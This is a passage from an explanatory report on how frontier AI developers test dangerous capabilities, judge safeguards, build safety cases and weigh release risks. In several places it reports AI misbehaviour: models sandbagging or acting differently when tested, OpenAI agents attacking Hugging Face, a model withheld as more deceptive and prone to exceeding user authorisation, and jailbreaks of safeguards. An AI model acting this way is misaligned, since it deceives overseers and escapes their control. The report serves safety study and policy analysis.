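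Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that remaining part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

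Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of people without them did, but that difference narrowly missed significance. People with models tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models could plausibly have reduced the chance of success modestly or more than doubled it.

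The trial is therefore good evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models but poor evidence against moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. So few people in either group completed it that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

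Experts and professional forecasters had expected much more uplift, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. One explanation for the lower uplift is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The models' own mistakes also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments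 and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the laboratory stage could have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. They expect more uplift in future trials. This is plausible, but some of the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and only a trial with newer models can show whether uplift has increased. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned against relying on inexperience as protection, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

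Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial, without laboratory work, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing model with open weights. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But it also acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence that neither model helps.

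Rigorous trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. According to METR's account, the Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during that time, and a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's account proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to each model. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a release, so it would not suit open-weight models.

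### When a model fails a test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. To do this with Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version trained without the usual refusals, gave it tools and time to reason, studied its failures to write better instructions, and reported the best score from several versions. Attackers may spend many months drawing out a model's abilities, so a test with weak elicitation can make the model look safer than it is.

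Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how testers elicit its abilities. In Anthropic's task of making a program faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Only the second result passed the 200-fold mark for eight hours of human work. AISI similarly found that Mythos Preview kept performing better in the simulated networks as it used more computing power, up to the limit AISI had set.

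People also differ in how well they get models to help them. In the Hong trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one, though people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Results from novices may understate what practised users could get from the same model.

Even with perfect elicitation, a small number of failures leaves a lot of room for doubt. If a model has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails 30 times in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

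(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A model that failed all 30 attempts could therefore still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. At a rate of 9.5%, 20 attempts would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one success. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, testers would need 299 attempts without a success. Running that many attempts would cost little for a short question but a great deal for a 32-step attack, and would hardly be possible in laboratory trials with people.

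The calculation assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more attempts doesn't solve this, because a deliberate failure can look like a real one. Testers can make tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning and study its internal activity, but none of these methods is certain. Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its work on Mythos Preview, it found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its written reasoning too much.

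### From "it has crossed" to "we cannot rule it out"

Developers wrote the early frameworks expecting that a model would clearly pass or fail a test. By 2025, simple tests could no longer show that the most capable models were safe, and more elaborate tests were too slow or too small to show that these models were dangerous. Developers began to apply stronger safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it had.

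Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 protections in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 did so much better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests that the company could not rule out the need. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave similar grounds in February 2026 for treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in cybersecurity.

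OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, but published no scores with the announcement. On 18 August it described its evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after further tests, it said it believed that Astra met the threshold when given the right tools and access. OpenAI had tightened its controls on the model during those 25 days instead of waiting for the result.

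Adding safeguards before a model is proven dangerous makes most sense when the safeguards take longer to build than the model takes to improve. A METR author estimated that recent classifiers for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a laboratory trial to prove danger may have no safeguards ready. Using classifiers early also shows which harmless scientific questions they block by mistake. Anthropic similarly argued that its decision on Opus 4 let it develop and refine the protections before it was sure it needed them.

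Precautions can deny scientists useful answers even if the threat never appears. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the Hong trial, and novices with those models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. This suggests that the level 3 protections may not have been necessary for novices in 2025, but the trial was too small to establish that, and its results came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide.

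"We cannot rule it out" is also a loose standard, because no finite set of tests can rule out an ability completely. The developer has to decide how much doubt is enough, and none of the four announcements included a figure. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that when Anthropic put Opus 4 under level 3, it said it had ruled out the need for level 4 but had not publicly defined that level, despite promising in 2023 to do so before reaching level 3. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Without a public definition, outsiders could not properly check what Anthropic had ruled out.

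Anthropic relied on that kind of judgement when it assessed Mythos Preview. It found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied its existing type of protection. For novel weapons, it conceded that the model already gave attackers "significant help" on a very literal reading of its policy, because it made them more productive in general. Anthropic decided that the threshold meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, which the model did not provide, and said it would probably revise the wording. By July the policy referred to replacing scarce expertise. For automated research, the model had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

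Anthropic therefore did not apply the next threshold every time it had a serious doubt. It had evidence for its conclusions, particularly the red-teamers' low opinion of the model's original ideas. But precaution was also easiest for known weapons, where the safeguards already existed. Anthropic had taken a different precaution for AI research when it launched Opus 4.5. It was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the older threshold, so Anthropic committed to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold.

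## Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

A hosted model that has crossed a threshold can still go on general release if its developer can keep people who would misuse it from getting dangerous help. The developer therefore tests the safeguards as well as the model. Ability tests usually use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, while safeguard tests keep all the safeguards on and measure how hard it is to get dangerous help.

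OpenAI at first tested ability and safeguards together, by repeating its ability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In 2025 it called that approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. A model that refuses a test question scores zero on it, so the score doesn't measure how long the refusal would hold off a determined attacker.

### The layers of protection

| Layer | What it does | How a developer can test it | What it may miss |
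|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Experts and automated attackers try to get the help anyway, and the developer records the time and money they need | Dangerous requests that look harmless |
| Input and output classifiers | Score each request and answer, and block the dangerous ones | Measure the share of dangerous requests caught and of harmless ones blocked | Misuse spread over many requests |
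| Account checks | Establish who is asking and keep banned users out | Count the accounts that testers can open without detection | Stolen credentials |
| Monitoring | Finds suspicious patterns and passes them to investigators | Measure detection rates and the time from alert to action | Harm done before anyone acts |
| Rapid repair | Corrects a weakness once somebody has found it | Time the repair of a newly found weakness | Use of the weakness before the repair |
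| Protection of the weights | Stops thieves from copying the model and removing the other layers | Hire outside specialists to try to break in | Employees with legitimate access |

OpenAI groups its protections against malicious users under three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that the developer would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, and that the people with access will not misuse the model. The developer must support at least one of these claims for every plausible route to severe harm. A vetted laboratory could therefore use a model that refuses very little.

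Anthropic described a similar design in October 2024, as a non-binding plan for its level 3 protections. Classifiers would score an answer while the model was still writing it. A model that needs little compute would then scan conversations more slowly and send anything suspicious to a stronger model, which could run for longer because no user was waiting. When somebody found a new way around the safeguards, Anthropic would retrain the classifiers on it.

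Several layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail on the same requests, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples, one request in ten still gets through. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, so the developer also has to test the layers together.

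The weights need protection because a thief who copies them avoids every other safeguard. Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, after they had given a reason, used a hardware security device and obtained a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights to expose intruders. In May 2025, the month it first applied the level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but sophisticated insiders are the people best placed to copy the weights.

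Monitoring is also difficult because it requires keeping records of prompts and answers, which many regulated companies wanted Anthropic to discard immediately. Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5, and kept the data for 30 days. It argued that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, and that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), regulated companies understood the argument but still could not use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

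As a compromise, Anthropic let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Its automated systems scan the records and send alerts to the customer's security team, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. The arrangement was in public beta by late November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It protects confidential material, but the safeguard now depends on how well the customer's staff respond to the alerts, and it would probably do little to stop a customer that was itself misusing the model.

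Some safeguards are meant to prevent harm by the model itself as well as by its users. OpenAI's framework allows a developer to argue that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it has sound values, that it follows instructions, that overseers would catch a harmful action, or that the system gives it no way to take one. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident showed that OpenAI should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed-off environments where it trains and tests models. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on its alignment, the model's tendency to act as people intend.

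### "Sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument"

OpenAI collects its evidence in two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results of the ability tests. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also includes evidence of how well the safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable gaps in the information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and considers what other developers' models already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

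The group has to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For every safeguard, OpenAI's staff must choose a way to measure effectiveness and a minimum result. But the framework doesn't state those minimums, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

In its separate framework for legal compliance, OpenAI promises to record why it considers the residual risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This could be more useful than a general promise of safety. For example, if a justification depended on the company fixing new weaknesses within a day, a week's delay would be a clear reason to reconsider it.

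GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policies set fixed safeguards for each safety level, backed by a promise to pause. The current policy relies on arguments instead. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, probably including a strong case that users can't reliably get round the restrictions for long. For automated research, the argument has to hold even if the attackers are teams backed by leading states or the developer's own employees, including its chief executive.

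Anthropic's own plan is to keep at least its level 3 protections. It calls for classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, intelligence about attackers and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report weaknesses. Someone who has both generations of classifier can test whether the newer one meets this minimum. But meeting it doesn't keep the risk constant, because a more capable model can do more harm each time an equally strong filter fails.

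Anthropic publishes its evidence in risk reports every three to six months. For each danger, it assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place and discusses whether the company meets its own recommendation to the industry. It analyses a new public model separately if the model is significantly more capable than those already covered.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the central principle is trust, because Anthropic relies on flexible arguments and can change the policy at any time. The reports reduce the need for trust a little. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what it describes in them, or to report noteworthy changes, so a reader can compare one report with the next. The reports don't solve the harder problem of deciding when an argument is strong.

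### What a robustness test measures

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. OpenAI suggests testing resistance to jailbreaks through red-teaming, public bounties and standard sets of attacks, and counting the jailbreaks that turn up in real use. It wants red-teamers' success reported relative to the resources they used. Almost any safeguard will fail if enough skilled people attack it for long enough, so a report that nobody broke it means little without the number of hours they spent trying.

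As with repeated failures in ability tests, many hours of testing without a successful attack still leave room for doubt. If skilled testers attack a safeguard for 1,000 hours and never succeed, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is still about three per 1,000 hours (solving e^(−1,000r) = 0.05 for a steady hourly rate r gives about 0.003). Equally skilled attackers who spent a total of 10,000 hours could then expect up to about 30 successes. A developer might accept that risk for a service with a few hundred vetted customers but not for one that millions of people can use.

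The developer needs to consider how much each successful attack reveals, as well as how many succeed. One jailbreak that works on almost every dangerous question is far worse than thirty that each produce a single partial answer. The developer also needs to know how quickly it can repair a weakness, since a safeguard that fails once a month and takes an hour to fix may be safer than one that fails once a year and takes three months to fix.

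In its own research, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its monitors check a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text that the model produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. That figure comes from training and internal use, so monitoring customers' use could take more or less. Still, a 20% increase in computing costs gives a company a strong incentive to decide that a lighter check is good enough.

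A reported jailbreak proves little when nobody has agreed what counts as failure, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Researchers at Amazon reportedly got Claude Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have prevented, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic answered that other available models could perform the same tasks and that defenders routinely did so. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

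Both sides could have been right about the facts, because the safeguard failed at what Anthropic had built it to do, but the failure may have added little risk. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian pointed out that the government had published no threshold, technical finding or independent review. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which was using an earlier Anthropic model to fix flaws in its Firefox browser, so he had an interest in keeping such models available. His complaint is still sound, because without them outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards had been good enough.

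### Why most alarms are false

Because very few users are trying to build a weapon, even an excellent classifier can flag mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless requests along with about 10 malicious ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
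|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

The classifier raises about 10,000 false alarms while catching about 10 real attackers, so only one alarm in a thousand is correct. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all by hand would take about 830 hours. If the 10 million requests arrived in a single day, the developer would need more than a hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Blocking every flagged request would avoid the need for reviewers, but about 10,000 harmless users wouldn't get an answer.

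False alarms fall disproportionately on people who work in related fields. A classifier for biological weapons will rarely flag a question about cooking or tax, but will often flag one about growing viruses. Suppose that biologists send 20,000 of the 10 million requests and receive half of the false alarms. The classifier then wrongly blocks 5,000 of their requests, or one in four, compared with about one in 2,000 for everyone else. The developer could accurately report an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even though many biologists would find the product close to useless.

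Security staff have a worse problem, because the wording of a request may not show whether it is harmless. An employee testing a company's defences and an intruder looking for a way in can ask for the same thing. A better classifier can't tell them apart if they differ only in who they are and whether they have permission.

Developers can reduce false alarms with a second check. Anthropic, for example, plans to have a stronger model review whatever a cheaper one flags. If the stronger model kept 99% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. One alarm in eleven would then be real, which human reviewers could manage. This assumes that the stronger model doesn't repeat the cheaper one's mistakes.

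Developers can also exempt users they have vetted. Exempting the biologists in the example would remove 5,000 false alarms and let them get answers again. The developer would then be relying on its vetting and on the biologists to keep their passwords safe.

### Safety cases and checklists

A developer could have every layer in the first table and still be unsafe, so a checklist of whether it has trained the model to refuse, installed classifiers and hired red-teamers doesn't show that its safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for a developer to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough.

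A safety case starts with a claim, such as "people with basic training in biology will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using this model". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones covering the routes to harm, which might include public accounts, vetted accounts with fewer restrictions, and stolen weights, then gives the evidence for each and the assumptions behind that evidence. For public accounts, the evidence might be a red-team result, and the assumption might be that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

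If the developer has excellent evidence on public accounts but none on stolen weights, the whole argument fails, though the same developer might meet nine out of ten items on a checklist. The argument's structure also lets critics who doubt the assumption about attackers' skill see which conclusions depend on it.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report already had part of this structure in 2025, because it matched each route to harm with particular safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted the term "safety case", which Google DeepMind already used, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could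 soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the guidelines now require someone from another team to write a dissent that looks for holes in the case for a training run, and the training team to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, might invalidate the case. The compulsory dissent may be the most valuable change, since people who have spent months on a model are badly placed to imagine how it could go wrong.

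But *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release to customers. They should produce better evidence about how a model behaves on its own, which matters for release too, but they add none about whether a customer could get help with a weapon. By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to the public. A required review is weaker than a required safety case, because the reviewers can decide what kind of argument they need.

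In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that full adoption of the guidelines would leave the industry far ahead of where it was, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry was that OpenAI was listing risks. This approach can turn a safety case back into a checklist. Showing safety from every listed risk is adequate only if the list is complete, which is hard to ensure for a system that may be better than its developers at finding routes they haven't considered.

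Anthropic has complicated the terminology by using "Safety Case" in its monitoring product for the file a customer receives when the system detects a possible threat. The file reports a suspected problem and contains no argument that anything is safe.

### Signs of a weak judgement

A developer that doesn't state a pass mark before testing can call almost any result a success. If it reports that red-teamers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, readers can't tell whether its target was 10 hours or 400. OpenAI requires a minimum result for each safeguard, which should prevent this inside the company, but the public would benefit only if OpenAI published the minimum alongside the result.

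Another bad sign is that the developer tested a different version from the one customers will use. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little testing beyond what it did for earlier ones. That is sensible when little has changed, and its framework calls for a new assessment if OpenAI lets users retrain the model, publishes the weights or adds significant features. But a new model can also be worse than the last in ways nobody intended. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow GPT-6 Astra within weeks, but OpenAI decided not to release it after tests found it more deceptive and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. OpenAI would have missed both problems if it had relied on the earlier model's results.

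The same caution applies to different settings of one model. A red-team result for the public version is poor evidence about a version with its classifiers switched off for trusted users. Nor does a false-alarm rate measured on everyday conversations reliably indicate the rate in a laboratory's conversations.

Evidence that comes only from the developer deserves less weight, even if everyone involved is honest. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account is one person's view, but he was well placed to know how much time the reports received.

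In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised outside tests of its safeguards only where it judged them warranted and could find a good tester. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, not on the classifiers meant to keep dangerous answers from the public.

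## Weighing benefits against added risk

Safeguards lower the risk of a release but rarely remove it, so the developer still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It can follow one of two basic rules, both of which use expected harm, the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size and added up over all the harms. Under a limit rule, the developer sets a maximum expected harm and rejects any form of release that exceeds it, however useful. Under a cost-benefit rule, it releases the model if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and chooses the form of release for which the benefit exceeds the harm by the most.

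### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer has estimated the benefit and harm of four levels of availability on a common scale. The numbers are invented.

| Level of availability | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit | Harm within a limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Vetted users | 30 | 4 | 26 | Yes |
| General hosted access | 80 | 30 | 50 | No |
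| Open weights | 100 | 200 | −100 | No |

A developer that maximises net benefit chooses general hosted access. If the developer instead limits expected harm to 10, it has to rule out that option. It then releases the model to vetted users, because this brings more net benefit than releasing it to partners alone, though 24 points less than general hosted access. It doesn't publish the weights in either case.

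The limit can look wasteful because it would also forbid a release with a harm of 11 and a benefit of 10,000, but it protects people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefit. A hospital whose computers fail in an attack may never have used the model, while the developer earns money from every customer. The cost-benefit rule adds the hospital's losses and the developer's gains together. It also treats an expected harm of 30 from many small frauds the same as one from a 3% chance of a disaster of size 1,000, although a society might reasonably fear the disaster more.

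Both rules depend on estimates that could be badly wrong. General access has the highest net benefit until its expected harm reaches 54, when its net benefit falls to 26, the same as for vetted users. In the earlier example of biological attacks, changing the assumed number of attempts from 20 to 5 or 80 changed the added risk by a factor of four in either direction. The same uncertainty here would put the expected harm of general access anywhere between 7.5 and 120. At 7.5 both rules favour general access, and at 120 both favour vetted users, so the choice of rule can matter less than the estimate of harm.

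The probability of a rare catastrophe is the hardest part to estimate, because there are few or no past cases. Benefits are easier to observe but hard to value. A developer can count the scientists who use its model, but it can't easily tell how much sooner a drug will arrive, or whether the scientists would have managed with another tool. It then has to weigh faster research against stolen money and deaths, and people disagree about how much each should count.

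Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded a verdict it had published in February. A developer can therefore assume a safeguard is working when estimating residual risk, even though some traffic never passes through it. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap doesn't show that anyone came close to making a weapon.

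### Measuring what a release adds

The harm figures in the table assume that no other model is available. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents less harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for working out the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The paper compares open weights with closed models and older tools such as web search, but a developer can apply the steps to any level of availability. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, is a simple case for showing how the steps work.

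1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here it might be a small criminal group that wants to break into company accounts.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails by hand or with older models, and some of them succeed.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email providers filter messages, browsers warn about suspicious sites, and many companies require a second proof of identity.
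4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The developer needs to know how many more accounts the group would break into with the new model than with the tools it already has. A demonstration that the model can write a convincing email doesn't answer that.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. Existing filters might catch the new emails too, or defenders might use the model to recognise them.
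6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether employees in a test behave as they would at work.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, against which good defences seemed hard to find. They thought existing research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models in general.

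Their verdict on software flaws applied only to the models of the time. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network, so a developer can't reuse an old marginal-risk assessment for a new generation of models. The fourth step also requires comparing a new model with older ones. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues instead measured what AI models add to the internet. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 was closer to what the step requires, though it was inconclusive.

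In the invented example, suppose a rival has put a comparable model on general hosted access, and the developer estimates that its own general release would now add only 9 points of harm. The net benefit rises to 71 (80 − 9) and the added harm falls below the limit of 10, so the developer would choose general access under both rules.

This change depends on a judgement that 70% of the original harm, or 21 points out of 30, would happen anyway. If the true share were 60%, the release would add 12 points, which is still over the limit. To estimate the share, the developer needs to know how good the rival's model is, how well its safeguards work, and whether attackers who failed with one model would switch to the other. It has limited information about all three, and a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure.

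The example also leaves the benefit at 80, which is probably too high, because doctors and programmers can use the rival's model just as attackers can. Suppose the added benefit of general access falls in the same proportion as the harm, to 24, for a net benefit of 15. Vetted users might still gain 20, because they would get abilities that the rival's public version blocks. If the harm from vetted users stayed at 4, the net benefit of vetted access would be 16, and the cost-benefit rule would narrowly favor it over general access. A developer that subtracts what rivals already provide from the harm but not from the benefit will release too widely.

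### How total risk climbs

If a developer measures added harm against what rivals have already released, the baseline rises with each rival's release. In the example, the first company to offer general access adds 30 points of harm. If four others follow and each adds 9, the total reaches 66. Each of the four stays within a limit of 10 points of added harm, but together they add 36, and total harm is more than six times the limit.

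Each follower can truthfully say that staying out would have removed only 9 points. Marginal risk correctly measures what one company's decision changes, given what everyone else has done. It can't limit the total risk, because no company is responsible for the total. The calculation also treats rivals' decisions as fixed, although companies' decisions may depend on one another. A company that would have waited may release early because it expects others to follow, and they may then cite its release as their baseline.

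OpenAI's capability thresholds use a fixed 2021 baseline, and Anthropic's use a 2023 one. These baselines are a partial remedy because rivals' later releases don't change them. But both companies may consider current rivals when they decide whether to proceed, so a model can clearly cross a threshold and still be released because it adds little to the risk from existing models. Publishing the added risk relative to both the fixed baseline and current models would at least show readers how much of the justification came from other companies' behaviour.

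In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic pointed to what other available models could already do. Any company with a similar model could make the same argument, including the first one to weaken its safeguards.

### OpenAI's conditions after a rival's release

OpenAI's framework is closer to a limit rule, although it sets no numerical limit. It lists factors for the Safety Advisory Group to consider when deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the expected benefit of a release is not one of them. As written, the framework holds a very useful model to the same standard as a less useful one.

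The framework has a separate clause for a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If it can "rigorously confirm" what has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
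- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune took this clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. The clause is somewhat narrower, because OpenAI may adjust the required safeguards but has not said how far it could adjust them or that it may drop them.

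The third condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the least careful company, but that company's safeguards still set the minimum. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet the condition. The main limit would then be the first condition, which is a marginal-risk test and has the weakness already described. Several companies could each conclude that their own change added no meaningful risk.

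Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three conditions because it lets outsiders object before other companies copy the change. It applies when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, but the Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' deployments in its ordinary reviews, using public evidence about their safeguards. Although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, the framework doesn't require it to say how much rivals' deployments counted in an ordinary review. OpenAI could therefore reach a more lenient verdict through an ordinary review without formally using the adjustment clause.

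### Anthropic's determination and its competitor commitments

Anthropic's policy describes how the company aims to ensure that the benefits of its models "exceed their costs". Each Risk Report must include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the identified risks and, if so, why. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals have already created.

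Anthropic's policy requires further explanation when the company finds that the risk from AI systems such as its own is high across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must then compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing further, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

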